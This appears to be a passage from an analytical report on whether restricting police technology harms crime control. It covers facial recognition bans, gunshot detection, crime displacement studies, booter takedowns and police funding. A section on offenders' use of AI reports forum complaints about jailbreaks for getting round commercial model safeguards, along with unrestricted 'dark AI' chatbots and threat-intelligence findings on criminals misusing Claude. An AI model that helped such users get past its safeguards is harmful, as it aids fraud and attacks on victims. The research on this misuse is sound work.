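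Some officers had a faster alternative in Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with more than 5,000 cameras in the city, which compared the faces of passersby with a list of wanted people and sent matches to officers through a phone app. French (2025) reported that it did this for two years despite a city policy against automated facial recognition for surveillance. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the arrangement broke the city's ordinance, which did not allow live facial recognition by an outside party. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025. A proposal to allow live facial recognition stalled in the council, and its sponsor withdrew it that August, citing a need for more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

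New Orleans therefore isn't a simple test of lifting a ban. The legal searches were too few to affect crime, and the council never approved the live alerts, which may well have led to more arrests.

Virginia's reversal had even less effect. A 2021 law barred local and campus police, but not the state police, from buying or using facial recognition without express authorization, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The legislature replaced it within a year. Governing (2022) quoted state senator Scott Surovell, who expected the new law to help police solve crimes and prosecute them more efficiently. Another supporter said the software would spare officers from looking through hundreds of photos.

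These arguments were about efficiency and included no evidence that the ban had let anyone escape. According to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), the new law also required the software to score at least 98 percent accuracy across all demographic groups in federal tests, and it barred police from using a match to apply for a warrant without other evidence.

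The legislature also ordered a study of how police used their new powers. No police department reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The state police had the software the whole time until they gave it up in March 2024, but they reported no use from 2022 to 2024.

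Puzzled by this, the department surveyed 199 police forces. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they had not used facial recognition in those two years. The other three said they had used it but had not reported it, two because the investigations were still open and one because it did not know it had to.

Most of the forces had never looked into the technology. Asked why, with more than one reason allowed, 67 said they lacked the money, 57 had never thought of it, 37 lacked the staff, and 22 didn't think it would help with their kind of cases. Only eight cited the difficulty of complying with the state's policy or its reporting rules.

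This survey may have missed some use, since a force that had searched unlawfully would be unlikely to admit it to a state agency. Even if a tenth of the answers were wrong, most Virginia forces would still not have used the technology after the ban ended, so the ban can't have prevented many searches by those forces. A lack of money and staff limited their use more than the law did.

### Chicago after gunshot detection

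Chicago is a better test of what happens when police lose a tool they actually use. In 2024, its gunshot detection system sent them 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month about sounds that nobody had reported by phone. The city switched it off that September, and supporters warned that police would respond more slowly and violence would rise.

*Chicago After Shotspotter*, an analysis by the University of Chicago Justice Project, used city records to check both warnings. In police beats that had microphones before the shutdown, officers' average response time to the most urgent emergencies, excluding reports of gunfire, fell by 4.2 minutes afterward, about twice the improvement in other beats. Violent crime in those beats fell by 11.3 percent and homicide by 32.1 percent between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025.

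Mayor Brandon Johnson presented the analysis as proof that he had been right to end the contract. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) objected that the 4.2 minutes came from comparing the six months before the shutdown, a spring and summer, with the six months after it, a fall and winter. Chicago gets far fewer urgent calls in the cold months, so officers reach them sooner, and the difference is greatest in the high-crime areas where the microphones were.

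The objection is right about the headline number, but the project also compared the first nine months of each year, which removes the effect of the seasons. In that comparison, response times improved by 2.36 minutes in the beats that had had microphones and 1.10 minutes in the others:

2.36 − 1.10 = 1.26 minutes

This difference-in-differences estimate is less than a third of the 4.2 minutes reported in the news. Its direction is still what one would expect if the alerts had been taking up officers' time, and it fits the earlier study in which responses slowed after the system arrived. But crime was falling across the country. A fall of the same percentage frees up more officers in a violent neighborhood than in a quiet one, so the formerly covered beats might have improved more than the others even if the microphones had stayed on.

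City Journal also doubted that there were enough alerts to matter, because police get 30,000 to 50,000 urgent calls a month. The extra alerts equaled 4 to 10 percent of that number. This objection is weaker than it looks because the alerts were concentrated in the busiest districts.

The crime figures are weaker evidence about the shutdown. Murders have fallen by nearly half over four years in both Chicago and the country. Within the city, the beats that police treat as hot spots had almost the same falls as the beats that lost their microphones, 11.1 percent for violent crime and 33.6 percent for homicide. The shutdown seems unlikely to have caused large harm, which agrees with Piza's finding that shootings had not fallen when the system arrived, but a fall of 30 percent could easily hide an increase of a few percent caused by the shutdown.

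Vargas told the city council's public safety committee in a letter that the analysis was never meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*. He promised a causal analysis, with data and code, for August 2026. But he defended the choice to measure all urgent calls other than gunfire. SoundThinking, which makes the system, had said he should have looked at response times to reports of shots. Vargas answered that the company had sold the product to the city as a way to reduce crime.

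SoundThinking is right that the analysis leaves out faster arrival at shootings, which was the system's most direct benefit. Without the alerts, Chicago officers may set out later for some shootings, by about a minute and a half if the lead was the same as in Kansas City, and may never hear about others that nobody reports. That delay can matter to a person who is bleeding, even if the shooter would have escaped either way.

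## Whether offenders move or adapt when policing changes

Most studies of police tools count crime inside one city or one group of streets. If plate readers in one town lead car thieves to steal in the next town instead, the count falls in the first town, but the region loses as many cars as before. Such displacement affects how much harm a restriction on police tools can do.

### The forms displacement takes

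*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for police published by the US Justice Department, lists five forms of displacement. Offenders may move to another place, wait for another time, choose another kind of target, change their method, or commit another type of crime. A car thief worried about license plate readers could work in the next town, steal at night so that the owner reports the loss only after the car has left the area, take bicycles instead, swap the plates before driving off, or turn to burglary.

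Guerette treats replacement separately. If police arrest a drug dealer and somebody else takes over the corner, the first dealer has not adapted, but sales continue. This matters for tools that mainly produce arrests, such as live facial recognition, because an arrest prevents less crime when another person is ready to take the arrested person's place.

A prevention project can leave people better off even if it displaces some crime. Guerette gives the example of a project that prevents 100 crimes in one area while 50 more occur elsewhere. A robber who turns to petty theft also does less harm. But displacement can increase harm if offenders switch to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

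Benefits can also diffuse from one type of crime to another. For example, a project against commercial burglary may also reduce shoplifting. Diffusion probably happens partly because offenders rarely know exactly where a patrol route ends or what a camera can see, so they also avoid places that nobody is watching.

### Buffer zones

To look for displacement, researchers usually draw a ring, called a buffer zone, around the streets where police did something new. They compare crime in the target streets, the buffer and a control area farther away, before and after the change. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced a way to combine these counts, the weighted displacement quotient. Here is an example with invented numbers:

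| Thefts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target streets (A) | 400 | 270 |
| Buffer zone (B) | 600 | 570 |
| Control area (C) | 2,000 | 1,800 |

The quotient divides the change in the buffer's share by the change in the target's share, where each share is relative to the control area:

(570/1,800 − 600/2,000) ÷ (270/1,800 − 400/2,000) = −0.33

Thefts fell by 10 percent in the control area, so without the police operation one would expect 360 thefts in the target streets and 540 in the buffer. The target streets had 90 fewer thefts than expected and the buffer had 30 more, so a third of the prevented thefts seem to have moved. The raw count in the buffer fell, which an analyst who ignored the control area could mistake for diffusion. A quotient above zero indicates diffusion, and one below −1 means that more crime moved than the operation prevented. The calculation makes sense only if crime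 fell in the target streets.

Researchers have to judge how wide to make the buffer. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies that used buffers of 50 meters around hot spots in Peterborough, England, 250 meters around streets in Bogotá, and 500 yards around convenience stores in Glendale, Arizona. A narrow buffer misses a burglar who takes a bus to another suburb. A wide one includes so much ordinary crime that researchers can't detect the displaced part, since 30 extra thefts stand out against 540 but not against 20,000.

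Crime counts in buffer zones also can't show whether offenders have changed their methods. Braga and colleagues cite the criminologists Barr and Pease, who warned that no study, however large, could settle whether displacement is complete, because some displaced crime may always fall outside the areas and offenses studied.

### What the reviews found

The figures that criminologists quote most often come from a review by Guerette and Kate Bowers of 102 evaluations. These covered situational crime prevention, which means making crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, for example with better locks. The evaluations checked for displacement or diffusion more than 570 times, and the two turned up about equally often:

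| Form | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The balance in the bottom row depends on the first row, because evaluators found diffusion more often than displacement only when they looked at nearby places. In the other 300 checks, they found displacement 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent of the time. Offenders who stay in the area but change what they do may therefore be a bigger problem than offenders who leave. Evaluators have also studied them less, and looked for a change of method only 49 times.

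These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the reviewers recorded any evidence consistent with displacement or diffusion, and many evaluations had designs too weak to establish either. The review also left out studies of targeted police tactics, so its results apply more to locks and lighting than to patrols. Guerette adds that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the gain.

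The main source on policing itself is the review by Braga and colleagues of hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on the few small places where much of a city's crime happens. The review covers 65 studies published by early 2017. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests in those studies.

Braga and colleagues could calculate an effect for 40 of the 46 tests that checked for displacement or diffusion. Crime near the hot spots fell in 29 and rose in 11, compared with the areas around control sites. Only one of the increases was statistically significant, in a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia. Violent crime at the patrolled sites fell by 23 percent relative to the control sites, and the patrols prevented 53 violent crimes after subtracting those that moved, according to *A location discrete choice model of crime*.

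On average, the areas around hot spots improved by 0.086 standard deviations, and the hot spots themselves by 0.132. Both effects are small by the usual conventions, which may be misleading here. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime* (2026) concluded that standard deviations are a poor measure for studies of places, and found a 16 percent fall in crime when it reanalyzed the evidence as percentage changes. Its conclusion also applies to the displacement results, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

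Studies in academic journals also reported larger effects at the hot spots (0.200) than unpublished papers and official reports did (0.060). If journals are also more likely to publish favorable results for nearby areas, the true average effect there is lower than 0.086.

*Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) reviewed 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder and found that reductions in crime spilled over into surrounding areas. But a review of 20 studies in which police or other agencies acted across a whole neighborhood or larger area found no significant displacement of crime or spread of benefits overall.

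### The Bogotá experiment

The strongest evidence against this consensus comes from Bogotá, Colombia. In 2016, Blattman, Green and colleagues randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets there to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services such as cleaning and lighting, both, or neither (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021).

The direct effects were modest, and much of the crime, especially property crime, seems to have moved to neighboring streets. In a 2019 version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a fall in total crime of more than 2 to 3 percent. They also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5 percent across the city.

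Their explanation is that police presence deters crimes of passion more permanently than crimes with a lasting motive. A man deterred from starting a fight by nearby officers has no reason to start one two streets away, but a thief who needs money still has a reason to steal elsewhere. If that is right, displacement should be worst for the crimes that many police tools target. Some of the 11 percent fall in car theft after towns installed fixed plate readers could be thefts that moved to towns without them.

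The size of the experiment may explain why its result differs from the earlier ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 750 streets get extra patrols and each has two fewer thefts, or 1,500 fewer in total. If those thefts move to 3,750 neighboring streets, each of those streets has an average of 0.4 more thefts in eight months. That increase would be hard to detect in a study of 20 hot spots, but it would cancel the whole benefit of the patrols.

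Braga and colleagues objected that streets with extra patrols lay next to control streets, so the patrols may have affected both. They also objected that the outcome measures combined robbery with property crime and left out theft from a person, and that the extra city services produced hardly any visible improvement. Blattman and colleagues built their analysis around spillovers between nearby streets, which weakens the first objection. The mixed crime categories are a more serious problem, because the theory about passion and calculation depends on telling the two kinds of crime apart.

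Bogotá is one of the experiments in Braga and colleagues' average, but it was far larger than most of the others and was designed to detect spillovers. A reasonable reading of both is that patrols rarely push all crime into nearby areas, but that displacement of theft can be large enough to make local figures look much better than citywide ones.

### Cameras in Stockholm and Medellín

Surveillance cameras are more like the tools that cities restrict than patrols are. Stockholm began installing them in its subway stations in 2006, at different times in different stations, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Priks (2015) found in *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* that crime fell by about 25 percent at stations in the city center. The reduction was in pickpocketing and robbery, which offenders tend to plan, and some of this crime moved to the surrounding areas.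 Preventing one crime cost about $2,000.

*The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) studied a program that placed cameras almost at random in Medellín, Colombia. Crimes and arrests both fell. The city had not hired more people to watch the screens, and prosecutors could not use the footage, so the cameras must have worked by deterring offenders.

The Inter-American Development Bank's *Video Surveillance Cameras in Medellín* reports that the cameras deterred about 67 crimes a month and that arrests fell by 11 percent. Recorded crime barely changed 120 to 300 meters away, so there was no sign of displacement or of the deterrent effect spreading. Some offenders may have moved farther than 300 meters, beyond the area the study measured. Another study, described in VoxEU's *Police monitored cameras and crime*, also found no significant displacement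 from cameras that police did watch.

The Medellín result suggests that visible surveillance can deter crime, which supports the police in the argument about restrictions. But it also suggests that offenders respond to the cameras themselves and know little about how the footage is used. A city that keeps its cameras but bans face-matching software might therefore lose little deterrence, although detectives would lose a way to identify suspects. A ban that removes the cameras would probably reduce deterrence more.

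### Takedowns of attack services

Offenders can move much more easily online than on the street. The best measurements are of websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. These sites, known as booters, have prices starting at a few dollars a month, and many of their customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

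In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of internet traffic and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One booter soon returned at a new web address. Collier and colleagues (2019) also found a significant drop that lasted a few weeks.

Police in several countries then tried again on a larger scale. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks the results; some of the researchers helped police choose the targets. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-three never returned, but the other 25 did, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. All 11 came back, half of them within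 42 hours.

The sites that returned after December had lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors, but attacks did not fall by a similar amount. Vu and colleagues counted attacks using two networks of decoy servers, which pose as the badly configured machines that booters use to amplify their traffic. They also used alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT and the attack totals that booters advertise on their own sites.

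Attacks also tend to dip around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues estimated a separate effect for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Converted from their regression coefficients into percentages, the changes were:

| Source | After the December 2022 takedown | Around Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 39% fall | 37% fall |
| AmpPot decoys | 43% fall | 24% rise (not significant) |
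| NETSCOUT alerts, UDP attacks | 16% fall | 18% fall |
| Booters' own totals | 13% fall | 9% fall (not significant) |

All four sources recorded a significant fall in UDP attacks, the kind most typical of booters, after the takedown. But two of them had recorded a fall nearly as large or larger a year earlier, when police had seized nothing, so Vu and colleagues treat the measured drop as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. The drop lasted about six weeks at most. The May seizures had no significant effect in any of the four sources.

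Even a six-week drop in attacks can matter to victims. After the takedown, the attacks recorded by one decoy network fell from about 45,000 a week to about 25,000. If the takedown caused the whole drop and it lasted six weeks, that network recorded about 120,000 fewer attacks as a result.

Customers and operators both adapted. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other seized site. Many customers therefore already knew where else to go. Operators announced their new web addresses on Telegram. After police seized nine booters for a second time, the median time between registering a new address and running the site on it was one hour. Attacks recovered while traffic to the returning sites stayed low, so customers had probably moved to new booters or other methods.

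This supports Rowley's complaint that offenders change faster than police can. The two waves of seizures were more than four months apart, and it takes time to gather evidence and complete the legal steps. But faster procedures might not have helped much. To keep attacks down, police would have needed a new wave about every six weeks, each as effective as the first, and the second wave was less effective.

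Advertising was cheaper and had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, though the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. The campaign probably worked on casual customers, many of whom thought booters were legal. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

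Police have also exploited displacement. When they closed AlphaBay, a large dark web market for drugs and other illegal goods, many of its users moved to Hansa, a rival that Dutch police were secretly running. In 2022 the National Crime Agency set up fake booters, expecting customers to arrive after the seizures. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months and showed a warning to people who registered.

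The evidence from drug markets is less precise than the attack counts. Décary-Hétu and colleagues (2023) studied online discussions of police crackdowns on the dark web. According to Vu and colleagues' summary, the deterrent effect was minor, with some users saying they had moved to other sites and others that they had stopped or changed how they worked. People on such forums have reasons to exaggerate both their fear and their toughness, and the study did not measure sales, so it cannot show how much of the drug trade the crackdowns stopped.

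### What displacement means for a local ban

Displacement reduces the overall harm from restricting a policing tool, but it can make things worse for the city that restricts it, because offenders pushed out by tools elsewhere may move there.

Suppose that four neighboring cities use a tool, and that each has 480 fewer thefts as a result, of which 120 move to nearby towns without the tool. These are the same invented figures as in the earlier example of a city with 10,000 thefts. One city now bans the tool, and its 480 thefts return. If the thefts that the other three cities push out also go there instead of to the towns, it gets another 360:

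480 + (3 × 120) = 840

Thefts rise by 840 in the city with the ban. The towns have 480 fewer, because thefts no longer move there from the city. Across the region, thefts therefore rise by 840 − 480 = 360. The city's police chief would be right to report 840 more thefts, but that figure would overstate the ban's effect nationwide.

The same reasoning is an argument against cities adopting a tool mainly because their neighbors have it. Each city would protect itself partly at the others' expense, so the national benefit would be smaller than the sum of the local benefits. A national rule on police tools avoids most of this problem for street crime, because few shoplifters will go to another country to avoid cameras. It does little about online crime, because a seller in one country can serve customers in another.

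If the benefits of policing spread to nearby areas instead of pushing crime into them, as Braga and colleagues found around most hot spots, a city's ban would harm neighboring towns too. No reviewer has shown which effect is larger for facial recognition or plate readers, because the trials and evaluations mostly concern patrols, locks and ordinary cameras.

No published study appears to show that offenders choose places because police there lack a tool. The Massachusetts comparison found no clear rise in crime in the cities with bans, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The movement in Bogotá was away from officers on the street, whom thieves could see. A ban on searching a photo database changes nothing that a thief can see. Offenders are more likely to notice when a city takes down its plate readers, and professional car thieves have the most reason to care.

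The closest evidence comes from the booters. Of the addresses that police seized in December 2022, 88 percent were registered in the United States, where authorities could readily take them over, compared with 69 percent of those seized in May 2023. The drop is consistent with operators moving beyond American reach, but the second group had only 13 addresses, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

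Researchers could test this idea with police arrest files, which usually give a home address. They could check whether the share of arrested people who live outside a city rises after a ban, compared with cities that have no ban. The test could be biased because facial recognition may be most useful for identifying people local officers don't know. A ban could then reduce arrests of outsiders even as more of them came.

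## What offenders use and what limits the police

Booter operators could have a new web address running within an hour, which shows that they can get around a seizure quickly, but not that offenders adopt new technology quickly. Rowley said in his June 2026 speech that offenders do adopt it quickly, and that they can buy cheap AI tools designed for cybercrime on a growing underground market. He also said that waiting for legislation would hold the police back. Researchers have examined in some detail how offenders use AI, but the evidence about what slows the police comes mostly from police leaders and their advisers.

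### What cybercriminals write about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied the customers of that underground market. They searched an archive at the University of Cambridge of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, using words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI model write software from plain-language instructions). They found 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

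They read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and used a language model to pick the other 2,603 as relevant to AI coding. The picked threads were longer and more detailed, but they made up less than 3 percent of the total, so reading them alone would have given a misleading picture. About one in five of the picked threads were unrelated to the subject.

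Sellers did advertise the tools that worried Rowley, chatbots without the usual safeguards, as "dark AI" under names such as WormGPT. But most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack with these chatbots or built working tools with them. People who said they had developed one widely reported product wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known trick. Interest in such products fell from early 2024.

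Ordinary chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. These people used them instead of web searches and cheat sheets, often in their legal day jobs. Beginners struggled because they couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum user discovering a new software flaw with AI.

Their explanation is that most cybercriminals were not held back by a lack of technical skill. Ready-made scripts already circulate on the forums, some of them free, and a beginner who can copy one has little reason to ask a chatbot for another. The harder problems are finding customers, moving the money and getting past the companies that block fake accounts.

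AI helped most in schemes that already relied on volume, such as websites that earn advertising money from search traffic, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, the gains were uneven. Website owners used AI to write more pages, but complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance scammers thought potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead of to them.

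Hughes and colleagues also found that the safeguards in commercial models made misuse harder. From late 2024, forum users complained that methods for getting around them, known as jailbreaks, were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open models, which were slower and less capable, but which users could run on their own computers and no company could update or switch off. One seller charged a dollar for an AI-made nude picture of a real person, which suggests that some buyers could not easily make such pictures themselves. Hughes and colleagues proposed tracking these prices to measure how well safeguards work.

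The AI models that criminals want to use have built-in rules, even if the criminals themselves follow none. In the earlier example of the race to find a software flaw, a commercial model's safeguards might add days to both the intruders' and the security team's work, unless the intruders have another tool that is nearly as good.

Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575. From January that year, forum users adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, such as websites, rather than attack code. Newcomers still complained that they lacked the expertise to get anything useful out of it. Others announced projects they had finished with AI, then found they couldn't make money from them. Rowley is therefore right that offenders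 took up AI quickly, at least in 2026, but few seem to have gained much.

Public forums leave out invitation-only groups, state hackers and anyone who talks only in private, and people who have found a profitable method may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling guides and tools for it, as happened with earlier methods. Where AI did help, as with mass-produced websites, the forums were full of advice. That argument is convincing for methods that many people can use at once, but less so for a newly discovered flaw in a company's software, which loses its value once other people know about it.

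### Fraud discussions on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymity network Tor. They sorted the communities by which of six stages of a fraud they dealt with, from learning the skills to laundering the money, and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

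| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skills (hacking) | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| All | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

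Mentions rose from about one a month before ChatGPT's release to nearly 30 a month afterward, but more than 60 percent of them were in the hacking community. The first mention in the community about carrying out fraud came 18 months after the release, and the first in the laundering community came 27 months after it.

The last two stages had so few mentions of AI partly because their communities are small. Outside the hacking community, AI came up in about 0.14 percent of posts and comments. At that rate, the last two stages would have had about 24 mentions between them, but they had eight. That is a third of the expected number, a much smaller gap than the one between eight mentions and 1,102.

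Mentions of AI are also a poor measure of its use. Someone who has a chatbot write a convincing email to a victim has no reason to bring it up in a thread about a bank's security checks, and much of the dealing between offenders probably happens in private messages. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether offenders rarely use AI in the later stages, have yet to adopt it, or just don't discuss it there.

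Victims' reports suggest that some offenders do use AI. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. That is about 5 percent of the $16.6 billion in losses the FBI recorded from all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. Victims often can't tell whether a message or voice was generated by AI, so the true share could be higher or lower.

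### Official assessments and an AI company's records

People who work against crime see more change than the forum researchers do. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), a report from the Alan Turing Institute and Lancaster University, described criminals' use of AI as being at an early stage but accelerating substantially, most clearly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and images of child sexual abuse. The report drew on four months of interviews and consultation with government, industry and law enforcement. Officials can describe the cases they have worked on, but those cases can't show how common AI use is among all offenders.

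Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* recommends that police adopt AI faster, with a new task force inside the National Crime Agency, Britain's body for fighting serious and organized crime. It also recommends using police intelligence to guide the testing of AI models, so that the models comply with fewer criminal requests. It does not present loosening limits on AI in general as the way to beat criminals.

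The National Crime Agency wrote in its *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) that technology is "almost certainly" reshaping organized crime, a phrase that means a probability of at least 95 percent on the agency's scale. It thought AI was giving people with little technical expertise the means to offend. But it also judged that the overall capabilities of cybercriminals did not increase in 2025 and that the threat from fraud had not changed substantially.

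These judgments can all be true if AI mainly helps more people commit familiar crimes. Harm grew in some areas. Investment fraud losses rose 55 percent, to £97.7 million, in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. A ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. To explain the greater harm from cybercrime, the agency pointed to a small number of very damaging attacks and to criminals who had become more effective at social engineering (tricking people into giving them access), rather than to better technology overall.

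The strongest evidence that AI is making some attackers more dangerous comes from the companies that make it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations in which state-linked groups, criminals seeking money and political activists used its Claude models. According to the security news site CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and an operation in which a group of Chinese undergraduates produced code for exploiting software flaws. CyberScoop summarized the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

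Anthropic had earlier analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them, about 560, had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they get AI to coordinate the steps of an attack, and no longer in their technical skill.

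Hughes and colleagues found almost the opposite, that AI helped mainly people who already had the skills. Differences between the two groups of offenders probably explain most of the conflict. Anthropic studied people it had caught misusing its models, while Hughes and colleagues studied anyone who posted on a forum. The 832 accounts can't show how many offenders use AI, since nobody knows how many offenders never used Claude, and a banned account may belong to someone whose attack would have failed anyway. But the undergraduates appear to have done work that used to require a far more experienced team, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI makes little difference.

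All of this evidence is also aging. The Dread posts stop in January 2026, and the National Crime Agency's assessment mostly covers 2025. The forum threads stop in July and Anthropic's cases in August. Companies have since released much stronger models, so offenders who can get around the safeguards could probably do more today than these sources show.

### What slows the police

Even if offenders are gaining from AI, rules on police use of it may not be what stops officers from responding. Legislation was only one of the four barriers Rowley listed.

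The first he named was money. The best-funded parts of the public sector spend more than £13,000 per employee on technology and data, he said, while the Met can afford around £6,000. If those are annual figures, matching the best-funded would cost the Met, which has 45,000 officers and staff, about £315 million more a year:

45,000 × (£13,000 − £6,000) = £315 million

Comparing the Met with the top of the range makes its position look worse than comparing it with the average would. Still, the gap is large relative to the £125 million the government has budgeted for Police.AI, its new national center for AI in policing, to serve every force in the country.

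Buying a system is also slow. Rowley described a 15-month process, with six months to define what the force needs, three months of talks with suppliers and six months to run the competition. Criminals don't face these procurement rules, so his complaint about rules is partly right. But the rules exist to protect public money and would apply equally to a new fleet of cars, so repealing every restriction on facial recognition would leave them in place.

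Suppose that checking a tool's effect on privacy and fairness adds three months to the 15 that procurement takes. Abolishing the check would cut the wait from 18 months to 15. Keeping the check but halving procurement time would cut it to ten and a half. The three months are invented, and Rowley's breakdown doesn't show how much of the 15 months, if any, already goes to such checks.

The Met's existing technology also makes simple work slow. To check someone's background, build a profile of an active criminal or map an organized crime group, officers often have to search 22 separate systems by hand. The force holds more than 2,200 datasets in over 600 systems. Officers often still have to visit a shop or office to collect security footage, sometimes on a CD. The Met is about to replace the system it uses to send officers to emergency calls, which derives from baggage handling software from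 Heathrow Airport in the late 1960s.

Finally, England and Wales have 43 separate police forces, and Rowley said that building modern technology 43 times was too expensive and slow. Graeme Biggar (2026), who heads the National Crime Agency, said in *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026* that too many decisions require agreement among 86 organizations. Inspectors wrote in *National Crime Agency inspection* that the agency's funding structure needed fixing so that it could respond better to new threats.

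Rowley's list is one chief's opinion in a speech that asked for money and reform, so he had reason to stress budgets. But he also argued against new legislation there, and could have blamed the law for much more than he did.

A rule against a tool makes no difference to a police force that couldn't afford it anyway. In Virginia, far more forces cited a lack of money as a barrier than cited the state's requirements. Rules on AI that hardly matter now could matter a great deal if police budgets grow and procurement speeds up.

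### Police data

Poor data would limit police AI even if forces had more money and no rules on using it. The Police National Computer, which holds records for forces across Britain, has been in service since 1974. *Police.AI*, an article from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, lists complaints about it, ranging from clumsy menus to the loss of whole sets of records. A replacement was due in 2020. By 2021 the cost of the replacement had risen 68 percent to £1.1 billion, and it was still not running when the article came out in 2026.

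That delay suggests that a single national force would not solve everything. Central purchasing can prevent 43 forces from paying separately for the same thing, but one failed national project holds them all back.

RUSI thinks the quality of the records may be a bigger obstacle than the age of the computers. Officers type in much of the data, and some of it is incomplete, wrong or selectively recorded. An AI system trained on such records can find patterns that reflect how officers fill in forms rather than how offenders behave. The government's plan to cut police paperwork could make this worse, because officers would record less data.

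A rule can therefore make the police more capable. If officers had to record offenses consistently, software could learn more from the records, although recording would take some of the officers' time. A duty to test tools for errors could also help by stopping a force from relying on one that doesn't work.

Criminals outpace investigators partly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Therese Chambers (2026), who helps run enforcement at Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, said that criminals move faster than traditional law enforcement can respond because enforcement is expensive and slow. She argued for using existing powers earlier. In one case, the regulator paused approval of a company's share offering because it resembled a known fraud scheme, and the company ended its fundraising less than two weeks later. By comparison, Chambers counted it as progress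 that ten investigations since July 2024 had reached a public outcome within 16 months.

### EncroChat

Offenders who ignore every rule can still lose a technological contest, as the EncroChat case shows. EncroChat sold encrypted phones that drug dealers used to arrange deals. French and Dutch police broke into the network and took it down in 2020. Biggar said that by March 2026 the British part of the operation had led to 2,437 convictions, mostly of serious drug criminals.

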